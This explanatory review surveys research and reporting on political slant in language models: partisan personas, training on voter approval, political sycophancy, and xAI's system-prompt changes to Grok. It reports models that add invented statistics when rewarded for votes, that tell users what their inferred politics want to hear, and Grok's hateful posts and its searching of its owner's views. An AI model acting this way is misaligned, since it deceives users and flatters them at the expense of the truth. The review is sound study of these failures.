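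Before the personas met one another, they rated both parties from 0 to 100. The gap between their ratings of their own party and the other was 15 points larger than the gap for the real people they were based on. Deleting the love and hate lists removed this difference. Deleting the party identity and the vote as well made the personas' gap smaller than the real people's.

The lists mattered less when the personas judged character. With every detail included, all the Democratic personas called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and all the Republican personas said the same of Democrats. Deleting the lists had almost no effect, and the judgements softened only when the researchers also deleted the party identity. The survey had no comparable question, so there is no exact human figure, but real parties are rarely unanimous. A chatbot told only that it is a "strong Democrat" may therefore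 express contempt for Republicans even if its instructions contain no list of enemies.

The researchers then put 500 personas on an imitation of Twitter, where they could share posts and follow each other. Full personas followed almost nobody from the other party, whereas 21.5% of connections among American legislators on the real Twitter cross party lines. Deleting the lists and the party identity brought the simulation much closer to this figure. Deleting them only from the personas' public profiles changed little, so the segregation came mainly from each persona's own instructions rather than from how it appeared to others.

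Michailidis and colleagues suspect that a model treats each line of a persona as an order to follow at all times, whereas real Democrats think about other things for most of the day. The researchers tried giving the personas a harmless interest, telling half that they loved soccer and half that they hated it, but the political divide stayed as wide as before.

The two studies differ somewhat on which side the models misrepresent more. Nudo and colleagues found that models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. With full personas, Michailidis and colleagues found about equal bias on both sides. The sides differed only after they deleted all the partisan details, when 46% of the Democratic personas but only 22% of the Republican ones said they would follow an opponent. In a study of Twitter users during the 2012 election, 33% of liberals followed conservatives and 20%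 of conservatives followed liberals. By that standard, the models represented Republicans fairly accurately but made Democrats too tolerant. However, the Twitter study covered only people who followed politicians, and a more recent experiment found no difference between the parties in how much people preferred to connect with their own side.

### Do partisan models reason like partisans?

People engage in motivated reasoning when they judge evidence by whether it supports the conclusion they want. A partisan may find a study of free childcare convincing if it favours the party's plan and look for flaws if it doesn't. Feng and colleagues found a similar bias in models trained on partisan text. The models were stricter about misinformation from the other side's media.

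The evidence from current chatbots is mixed. Dash and colleagues (2025) found human-like motivated reasoning in models given personas with traits such as a political affiliation. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) asked whether models without a persona do the same. They took four experiments originally run on a total of 8,558 people and repeated them with ten models. In one of the originals, people read about an American energy law, and those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position.

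The models did not follow the human pattern. The researchers compared how support for a policy varied between the versions of each experiment, using a rank correlation that would be 1 if people and models ranked the versions in the same order. GPT-4o mini scored 0.53 on the energy experiment but −0.26 on another about oil drilling and immigration. No model had a strong correlation on any of the four experiments. Seven of the ten models answered too rarely in at least one experiment, so the comparison has many gaps.

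This doesn't contradict Dash and colleagues, because a model without a party has no partisan conclusion to favor. In a more relevant check, Pate and colleagues gave some models demographic personas and still found no human-like pattern. But they did this in only one experiment, on attitudes to fracking and carbon nanotubes, where party loyalty was not the main issue. Their method also looks only for biases that people show, so it would miss a model that is biased in a different way.

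A better test is whether a partisan persona changes its mind as a real partisan would. In 2019, 526 American voters read balanced briefings on subjects such as immigration and healthcare and discussed them at an event called America in One Room. Before and afterwards, they rated statements about their political opponents from 0 to 10, such as that "those people" don't know enough. On average, their hostility fell slightly, by 0.21 points.

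In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) gave models personas that matched the voters in party, age, income and other details, and gave them the same kind of briefings. GPT-5.1's personas became 0.50 points more hostile. The personas of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B became less hostile, as the voters did, but their hostility fell five to seven times as much. DeepSeek V3's personas hardly changed. The table compares GPT-5.1 with the voters by party, and positive numbers mean more hostility.

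| Group | Change in real voters | Change in GPT-5.1's personas |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −0.07 | +0.37 |
| Republicans | −0.37 | +0.41 |
| Independents | −0.26 | +0.69 |

GPT-5.1's Democratic and Republican personas hardened by about the same amount, but real Republicans had softened more than real Democrats, so the Republican personas ended up further from their real counterparts. The independent personas were the furthest from theirs. This resembles DeepSeek's treatment of neutral users on X, and suggests that models may have the most trouble playing people who take no side.

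Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefings with articles on pasta, gardening and chess. The personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini then became 0.75 points less hostile, so some of the change in every model may come from adding any text to the prompt. Compared with these articles, the political briefings made GPT-5.1's personas 1.25 points more hostile and Gemini's 0.61 points less hostile.

In another variation, the questions named the party instead of referring to "those people". GPT-5.1's personas became 0.24 points harsher about the other party and 1.09 points kinder about their own. Gemini's became kinder about the other party and harsher about their own. Wali and Tayyab conclude that each model conforms to its own stereotype of a partisan instead of reasoning from what it has read, though they admit that answers alone can't establish this.

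The comparison with people is also not quite fair, because the voters met their opponents in moderated discussions, which may have softened them more than the reading did. When the researchers added a simulated discussion, GPT-5.1's hostility rose by 0.17 instead of 0.50. GPT-5.1 also moved the wrong way on four of five questions about opponents but only 12 of 47 policy questions, which looks more like a prejudice about people than a general failure to weigh evidence.

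These studies all used instructions to create their personas, and none trained a model on a party's positions and then checked how it judged evidence. Graham and colleagues found that training and example answers can have quite different effects on a model's positions, so the results for instructed personas may not carry over to trained ones.

### Approval of manipulative messages

Partisans may also excuse unfair tactics by their own side. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had six small open models rate how likely they were to endorse 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). Half of the tweets used slogans, name-calling, emotionally loaded language or appeals to fear, and half used no such technique. The models answered as a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social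 media user.

| Persona | Plain tweets | Tweets using a manipulative technique |
|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 2.92 | 2.10 |
| Left-leaning user | 3.36 | 2.41 |
| Right-leaning user | 3.43 | 3.43 |

Taking a side did not in itself make the models more tolerant of manipulation. The left-leaning persona penalized manipulation slightly more than the typical user did, while the right-leaning persona made no distinction between manipulative and plain passages. The pattern was weaker for passages from news articles, where the right-leaning persona slightly preferred the manipulative ones (3.55 against 3.39) and the left-leaning persona the plain ones (3.15 against 3.04).

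The models may have learned to associate the right with slogans and fear, and act accordingly. The messages' political content could also explain the result, because Antelmi and colleagues sorted them by technique and subject, not by which side they supported. If more of the manipulative messages expressed right-wing views, a right-leaning persona would endorse them and a left-leaning one would reject them because of their content. Showing each persona the same claim in plain and manipulative wording would distinguish between the two explanations.

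## Rewarding a model for votes, attention or agreement

A model can pick up partisan habits without seeing any partisan text if its training rewards it for pleasing an audience. Suppose a party has a model write pairs of speeches about its childcare plan, asks voters to pick the better speech in each pair, and trains the model on the winners. At first, one speech in 20 contains an invented statistic. Voters like precise figures, so a speech with an invented statistic beats one without 60% of the time. Both speeches contain an invented statistic in 0.25% of pairs, and exactly one does in 9.5%, so 0.25% + 0.6 × 9.5%, or 5.95%, of the winning speeches contain one. If the model matches the winners exactly each time, about 25% of its speeches will contain invented statistics after ten rounds.

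Nobody in this example wanted the model to lie. The model produced the fault by accident, and the voters' choices made it more common. Insults to opponents would likewise spread or die out depending on whether voters liked them.

### Speeches for simulated voters

El and Zou (2025) ran a very similar experiment in *Moloch's Bargain*, using two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 1,024 candidates for Congress, a model wrote competing one-paragraph campaign speeches from the candidate's biography. El and Zou told it to make each speech as compelling as possible while staying faithful to the biography.

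GPT-4o mini played the voters, using 20 characters from a dataset of personas, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character commented on two speeches and voted for one. In the simpler training method, the researchers trained the model on the speech that won the most votes, together with the reasoning the model had written before it, and discarded the other. In the second method, they also trained the model to predict the voters' comments, so that it could learn why a speech had won.

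They then had the trained and untrained models write speeches for 1,024 other candidates. Simulated voters chose between the speeches, and GPT-4o checked each one for disinformation and populist language.

| Model and training | Votes won against the untrained model | Speeches with disinformation | Speeches with populist language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 5.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen, winning speeches | 52.4% | 7.0% | 30.0% |
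| Qwen, winning speeches and comments | 53.0% | 7.2% | 29.9% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 5.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama, winning speeches | 54.2% | 6.4% | 24.5% |
| Llama, winning speeches and comments | 54.9% | 6.4% | 25.0% |

The paper's summary reports that a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but these figures come from different models. The 4.9% is Llama's gain in percentage points over an even split. The other two are relative increases for Qwen trained on winning speeches, which gained only 2.4 points in vote share. Qwen's disinformation rate rose from 5.7% to 7.0% of speeches, or 1.3 percentage points, and its rate of populist language rose by 3.3 points.

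"Disinformation" here means any number or statistic that GPT-4o found in the text but not in the biography. This would include a correct figure from elsewhere and miss a lie that had no number in it. To detect populism, GPT-4o looked for charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while the trained versions had the candidate opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". El and Zou accept that populism can express real public feeling. They count it as a fault, where a party might count it as a success, because it tends to oversimplify issues and set groups against each other.

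### How strong the evidence is

Qwen's increase in disinformation amounts to about 13 speeches out of 1,024, which could be chance. The rate rose in all four comparisons, which makes chance less likely. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, disinformation did not change on average, and in one of the four comparisons it fell by 12%.

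The increase in populist language was more consistent, appearing in all four comparisons with the second group of voters too and averaging 19.3%. El and Zou suggest that populist language appeals to many kinds of people, whereas voters' liking for invented figures may depend on details that the shorter descriptions left out. The size of the increase is still uncertain, because differences of about two percentage points can evidently arise without any training. The untrained Llama used populist language in 23.0% of speeches in the first experiment and 20.9% in the second, although the choice of voters could not have affected it. The researchers also didn't train a copy on randomly chosen speeches, which would have shown how much of the change came from the votes.

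The judge, GPT-4o, is another source of error. The researchers checked 20 of its decisions on each fault and agreed with 18, but 20 is too few to show how reliably it detects such small changes.

The simulated voters are the biggest limitation. They read two paragraphs and knew nothing else about the candidates, so they couldn't catch a false figure or hear a journalist correct it. Real voters might punish a candidate for lying. El and Zou tested one of their trained models on people, but only with product descriptions. People preferred the trained Llama's version in 56.2% of 925 choices, which suggests that descriptions written to please simulated shoppers can also please real ones. The test doesn't show whether the campaign speeches would win real votes.

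A campaign could copy the method cheaply, since each training run took one or two hours on a single graphics processor. OpenAI's service blocked the researchers' attempt to train GPT-4o mini on the election task, but nothing similar stops people from training open models.

El and Zou also rewarded models for attention. The models wrote posts about news articles and were trained on the posts that simulated users "liked". When Qwen also learned from users' comments, the share of its posts with unsupported numbers rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. With the same training, Llama's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, even though its posts became more popular. The same reward can make a fault more common in one model and less common in another. El and Zou call the harmful changes emergent misalignment, but the changes appeared in the task the models were trained on, and the experiment did not test whether they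 spread to other tasks.

### How approval teaches agreement

Companies have also rewarded chatbots for approval from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta trained a scoring model on the "Love" reactions that people gave to about 0.1% of its chatbot's messages. Meta combined this score with others for helpfulness and safety, which should limit the harm from rewarding approval.

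When the person who asks a question also judges the answer, agreeing with them is an easy way to get a good score. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model telling users what they seem to want to hear. Perez and colleagues documented it in 2022 with test questions written by language models. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite that work as evidence that sycophancy tends to increase with model size. They add that it often gets worse after preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

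A sycophantic model agrees with whoever is using it, whereas a slanted model favours one side. It praises free childcare to a supporter and criticises it to an opponent. This can conflict with the party line. If a party rewards its chatbot for pleasing supporters, and the supporters are angrier than the leadership, the chatbot will learn to sound like the supporters.

The human ratings used in preference training encourage agreement, but they also encourage truthfulness. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used 23 features of answers to predict which of two answers people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but people also preferred truthful answers. No single feature had an effect of more than about 6 percentage points on an answer's chance of being preferred.

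Shapira and colleagues studied what happens when these two preferences conflict. They took factual questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public scoring models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then generated several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Generating more replies made the chosen one more likely to agree with the user on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less likely to agree on the others.

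A reward can only amplify agreement that the model already produces some of the time. If a model gives a correct fact with high confidence and almost never agrees with a mistake about it, training has few agreeing replies to reinforce. Political questions often have no single correct answer, so training probably has more agreement to amplify, but the experiment did not test them. Shapira and colleagues also suspect that sycophancy increases most when the same person writes the question and rates the answer, as when users react to replies in a chat, but they have not tested this.

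Reward training is not always the main cause of sycophancy. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) examined a chat model called Starling. It was more positive about a poem 70% of the time when the user liked the poem, compared with 7% when the user disliked it. But Starling had been nearly as sycophantic before its reward training.

Developers can also subtract points for agreeing with the user. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward with separate settings for political lean and sycophancy. Raising the penalty for sycophancy made the model's ratings of a text depend less on whether the user liked it, though some of the effect remained. With such a reward, a party could in principle train a chatbot to favour its positions without training it to flatter users. Developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when an answer takes sides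 only through what it emphasises.

### A user's identity and a user's opinion

A chatbot may learn a user's politics from an opinion in the question or from personal details. To separate these two cues, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 short news items for *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. Each item covered a subject such as welfare or energy and included evidence for both a left-leaning and a right-leaning view. The researchers asked 13 models for an opinion on each item.

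In one version, the system prompt described the user as one of the Pew Research Center's nine political types, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives". In another, the user argued for one side but gave no personal details. A third version included both the description and the argument, and a fourth included neither. Three LLM judges scored the answers from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

All 13 models moved their answers towards the politics of the type of user described. The gap between answers for right-leaning and left-leaning users was 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, but only 4.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. When users stated an opinion instead, Llama's gap was 10.3 points, while Kimi moved against the user's opinion, with a gap of −5.2. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the two kinds of sycophancy was −0.76, so the models that responded most to identity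 tended to respond least to opinions. Someone who tested Kimi only with stated opinions would wrongly conclude that it resists sycophancy.

Telling a model both the user's political identity and the user's opinion moved it about as far as the stronger of the two did alone. When the two conflicted, some models followed the identity. Kimi moved 6.9 points to the right when a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, so it was responding to the group's usual views rather than the user's stated opinion.

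The judges also recorded how the answers were one-sided.

| What the model knew about the user | Treated one side as the only defensible one | Left out one side's facts or arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| Political type | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

Answers based only on the user's political type could lean heavily to one side while looking fairly balanced. A user who had expressed no opinion might not notice the slant.

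The experiment probably exaggerates how much models guess from identity. The descriptions included the group's politics, so the models had little to guess. The descriptions also appeared in the system prompt, next to a request for an opinion, and a model could have taken them as an instruction to write from that point of view. Fu and colleagues moved the information out of the system prompt for two models and still found both effects, so its placement probably doesn't explain all of the shift. The exact sizes of the effects are also uncertain, because the judges' scores correlated only moderately (0.63) with human ratings of 100 answers.

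The researchers also gave five of the models political personas of their own. The personas changed the models' initial answers, but hardly changed how far a user could shift them. A party therefore can't rely on a persona to keep its chatbot from drifting towards each user's views.

Sycophancy may explain part of the left-leaning slant that researchers find in chatbots. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70–77% of the questions. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to 14–43%. When the user was instead described as a "progressive Democrat", it rose only to 85–93%.

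The difference arose partly because the models started near the Democratic end and had less room to move left. But they also seemed to answer as if the user leaned left. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked which answer an unidentified user wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. This doesn't show that the slant would disappear with a truly neutral question. A model might also treat "as a conservative Republican" partly as a request for a conservative answer.

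### ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms

Most people don't tell a chatbot that they are conservative Republicans, but ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, reports a test with 160 American users in five states with competitive Senate races, from 31 October to 3 November. Participants installed a browser extension that used their own accounts to ask ChatGPT about candidates, the government, voting and local election news. It asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off, because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes.

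Two LLM judges scored each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side) and were not told which answers had used memory. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own side, which is less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The average would change by about this much if one answer in 12 moved a full point towards the participant's side and the rest stayed the same.

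Single answers can change much more than this small average. One Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer that scored 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote made such a recommendation, both with memory on. The slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone.

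The shift was much smaller than those Fu and colleagues found. This is unsurprising, because they gave their models an explicit political profile and asked for an opinion, while ChatGPT had to rely on what it remembered about the user and often answered factual questions. The shift also isn't necessarily flattery. If ChatGPT remembers that someone worries about medical bills, it may say more about healthcare, which could favour one party without any attempt to please the user.

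The Algorithms+Elections Project calls the analysis preliminary and warns that the numbers may change. The analysis covers only one chatbot over four days. Turning memory off may not remove all personal information, since a model can often still see the user's name and approximate location. A team at MIT is also studying how election answers vary between users, and its researchers told the New York Times that it was too early for firm conclusions about bias (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

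### Rewarding truthfulness

Rewarding a model for truth instead of approval may still give it a political slant. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, researchers trained scoring models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four sets of facts, covering subjects such as science and common misconceptions, and three sizes of the open model Pythia. The scoring models then rated 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of fact set and model size, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap was usually wider for larger models.

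The researchers tested two possible explanations for the slant but did not determine its cause. Political content in the training facts could not explain it, because they found very little such content and removed it. Style could not explain most of the slant either. If "not" appeared more often in both false and right-leaning statements, for example, a scoring model might penalise the word in both. But a simple model that learned only from sequences of three words showed a similar slant on just one of the four sets.

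Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that the slant is unavoidable. Hagendorff reasons that honesty means following the best evidence, which people on the far right more often reject on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, and that liberals put more stress on avoiding harm and being fair, while conservatives give more weight to loyalty and authority. On this view, a developer who removes the slant makes the model less honest or more harmful.

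The detailed results don't fit the argument about honesty very well. In the scoring models trained on facts, the slant was strongest on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, while climate change did not clearly stand out. On the death penalty and taxes, those models gave higher scores to the right-leaning statements. The argument about harm doesn't explain the experiment either, because the training rewarded only truth.

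The slant could instead come from pretraining data. Ceron and colleagues found a surplus of left-leaning documents in pretraining collections, and models may have learned from it to associate left-leaning wording with reliable text. The statements themselves could also cause the slant, because GPT-3.5 wrote all of them and may have made the left-leaning ones sound more plausible.

A model that favors reliable news sources can look politically biased. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) found that models' apparent bias against right-leaning news outlets became much less clear after accounting for how trustworthy each outlet was. The most extreme outlets on both sides had low trust scores, but more of these outlets were on the right.

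Scoring models don't lean left on every measure. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the preferences of seven open scoring models with Americans' survey answers and found the closest match with less-educated people from the South. One of the seven, UltraRM, had preferred left-leaning statements in the earlier study. The two tests measure different things, so a model can prefer the left-leaning statement in most pairs and still score survey answers in a pattern close to Southerners' responses. It is also unclear how much of the slant from truthfulness training would reach users, because the earlier study tested only the scoring models and did not use them to train a chatbot.

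## Instructing a finished model to take a side: Grok and the chatbots of partisan platforms

An operator can add or remove a system prompt in a minute because, unlike training, it doesn't change the model's internal numbers. The model predicts each word of its answer from the prompt and the user's question.

A system prompt also has limits that training does not. It can state a few facts, but it can't teach the model a skill or a large body of knowledge. Its effect can be weakened by the user's messages, by web pages the chatbot reads and by habits from training, such as refusing to endorse candidates. It affects only the products that include it, so a company can sell the same model to other businesses without the slant.

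Even so, a short instruction can have wide effects. It is part of the model's input for every answer, including answers on subjects its writer never thought about. A few words can also suggest a whole persona, as training examples can. The phrase "politically incorrect" doesn't mention taxes or immigration, but people who describe themselves that way online often have strong opinions on both.

### How far a persona moves a model

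*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) measured such effects by having seven open chat models take the Political Compass quiz as each of 200,000 invented people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach and a French filmmaker. Even before the researchers added political labels, the personas spread the models' answers across much of the compass. Larger models' answers spread further, covering 35% of the compass for Llama 3.1 8B and 49% for the 70-billion-parameter version, and 14% for the small version of Qwen 2.5 and 37% for the large one. Personas connected with business tended to move answers to the economic right, and those connected with history tended to move them to the left, though some descriptions contained political hints of their own.

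The researchers then added the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every description. The table shows the average change for two pairs of models on scales from −10 to 10. Positive numbers mean a move to the economic right or towards authority.

| Model | "Right-authoritarian": economic | "Right-authoritarian": social | "Left-libertarian": economic | "Left-libertarian": social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
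| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

On social questions, the right-authoritarian label moved the large Llama about twice as far as the small Llama, and the large Qwen five times as far as the small Qwen. On economic questions, the two Llamas moved about equally. The left-libertarian label mostly had smaller effects, probably because the models already leaned that way. It moved three of the four small models to the right on economic questions, possibly because "libertarian" suggests free markets in American usage.

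Larger models are probably better at playing a part, which would make them easier to steer with a one-line instruction. But Bernardelle and colleagues tested only three large models and warn against treating the results as a general law. The models also had to choose from fixed answers, and rewording the instructions shifted the positions of both large and small models.

An operator can also give a model a lean that users never see. *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (Lasser, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which experts worked with an AI agent whose system prompt contained a secret lean. Their decisions followed the lean 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The task had low stakes and little to do with values, so people might resist more on a political question. The essay considers what it would mean for governments to use system prompts openly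 to steer their own work.

### Grok's unauthorised instructions

Grok is the best-documented case of an owner trying to change a chatbot's politics through instructions. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in 2023. Users of X, Musk's social network, can tag Grok in a discussion and get a public reply. xAI says it aims to make Grok "maximally truth-seeking" and politically neutral. Musk has also advertised it as the most "based" chatbot, which Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* explains as meaning the least compromised by liberal dogma.

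In February 2025, users discovered an instruction in Grok's system prompt that stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Nobody disputes that the prompt was the cause. The company removed the instruction and blamed an employee.

On 14 May 2025, Grok's answers to unrelated questions began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that journalists, courts and human rights groups have widely disputed. One user had asked only for a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). In a statement printed in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" made to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning. xAI said the change directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political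 topic".

The instruction is almost certainly the cause here too. xAI admitted it, and the behaviour began suddenly and lasted only hours. It also looks like the result of applying an instruction about one subject to every conversation. But xAI did not publish the wording or name the person responsible. Grok's posts blaming a "rogue employee" are not independent evidence, because a model can identify who edited its prompt only if that information is in text it has been given.

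Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that this was the second time in three months that xAI had blamed an employee's unapproved change. The company promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, in the first published version xAI told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and gave it truth-seeking and neutrality as core beliefs.

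### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

In June, Grok told a user that violence from right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On 4 July, he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend, according to PolitiFact, the company added instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user, citing the conservative Heritage Foundation, that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

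On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. By that afternoon, it had stopped giving public text answers and xAI was deleting posts, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

The company apologised on 12 July. It blamed an update to code that prepared Grok's input on X, which had been active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model", as NDTV's *We deeply apologise* quotes it. Gold, reporting for CNN, adds that the update made Grok draw on existing X posts, including extremist ones. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced xAI's more detailed account. The company had run experiments, including ablations (removing parts of the instructions to see what changes), and traced the behaviour to three lines:

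- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engaging the user above its core values and continue whatever hatred was already in the discussion.

This makes instruction the likely main cause, because removing one line at a time is a good way to find which line is responsible. But xAI ran these experiments on its own system, and outsiders can't easily repeat them. Willison reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the first of the three lines was missing from the prompt history xAI had published since May. People who relied on the public repository would not have seen an instruction that xAI considered decisive. xAI also removed the published "politically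 incorrect" line at about this time, so it is unclear how much that line contributed.

The claim that the problem was independent of the model is only partly convincing. The update may not have changed the model's training, but training determines how a model responds to such instructions. A model with more stable behavior might have matched the tone of an angry discussion without praising Hitler.

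This episode is better evidence that a persona and a reward for attention can bring out hatred than that pushing a chatbot to the right makes it extreme, though people often treat it as proof of the second. The three lines contain no policy positions. They describe a persona that offends people, matches its audience and tries to hold attention. Grok was also abusive in ways that had little to do with American politics. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* mentions insults to Polish politicians and to Turkey's president. The weekend's instructions to distrust the media may still have helped push the hatred in one political direction.

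### Searching for Musk's opinion

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, in the same week. Users noticed that it sometimes searched X for Musk's views before answering a political question. When someone asked whom it supported in the New York mayoral election, it studied polls, turned to Musk's posts and warned that a candidate's minimum-wage plan "could conflict with Elon's vision". That example comes from AFP, whose own tests found that Grok did not cite Musk in most cases. A question about the best type of mango did not lead it to Musk either, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*.

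Willison got Grok 4 to print its system prompt and found no instruction to consult Musk. The prompt did contain the sentence "You are Grok 4 built by xAI". Willison's best guess was that the model had learned that Musk owned xAI, and so looked up Musk's opinion when someone asked for its own.

xAI confirmed the main part of this on 15 July, in a statement that Willison (2025) copied. It added that when users asked for Grok's surname, the model searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, so one week's failure had become the next week's search result. The immediate cause was therefore web search, directed by what the model knew about its maker. This is fairly firmly established, because an outside examination and the company's account agree. A party might meet the same problem if it told a chatbot only who had built it.

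xAI responded by changing the prompt again. *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), a third-party copy, contains a more careful version of the "politically incorrect" line, which requires empirical evidence rather than anecdotes. xAI had already told Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume bias both in the media and on X, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*.

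### How far the instructions moved Grok's politics

The best evidence on the prompts' effect comes from a New York Times test, described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, under the different system prompts that xAI had used. Under the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but under the 6 July prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

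The instructions evidently worked, but not on every answer. By 11 July, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the newspaper, as quoted by FlowingData.

A version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is strong evidence that the instructions caused most of the slant in the public version. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the think tank Brookings, instead attributes Grok's move to the right mainly to fine-tuning. Its example is from July, when Grok's answer to a question about the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation. Musk called the answer "idiotic"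 and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day it had changed to low fertility rates. Either fine-tuning or a new instruction could have caused that change, but the test with old prompts gives more reason to suspect the instructions.

Musk instead says Grok is hard to move because the internet contains far more left-wing than right-wing text. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in pretraining data, which could explain why the instructions failed to shift some answers, but not why a third moved further left.

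### Balance, or the owner's line?

Musk argues that other chatbots lean left and Grok corrects for it, and he has shared research that placed Grok closer to the centre than its rivals. If the rivals do lean left, a push to the right could bring a chatbot nearer the centre. Critics reply that the changes followed Musk's personal complaints about single answers. The record supports the critics on this point, since Musk objected to the answer about deadly right-wing violence even though research supported it. Correcting answers in response to such complaints amounts to a party line, even if the results sometimes fall near the centre.

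Later episodes fit both readings. In November 2025, Grok's answers rated Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, takes this as a sign that imposing an ideology on a model has unexpected results. That is plausible, but Uren does not test whether instruction, training or search caused the flattery. Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, reported for Fox News that Musk and X promoted Grok 4.20 in March 2026 as "BASED" and less politically correct than its competitors.

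The best evidence for xAI's claim of balance comes from a test by the benchmarking firm Vetto. It measured neutrality in 54 scenarios, each a conversation of 26 to 30 messages with a simulated user. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time on a single attempt, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 57% and GPT-5.5 at 34%. Four models judged the answers, and Vetto acknowledges that model judges can be politically biased too.

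Alaska News' *AI chatbots are weighing in on Senate races from Alaska to Maine* (2026) got a different result with questions about candidates. It tracked four chatbots in six races for two months before the midterms and found that Grok leaned Republican. The two results are compatible, because a model can stay neutral through a long conversation and still favour one side when it searches the web to answer a question.

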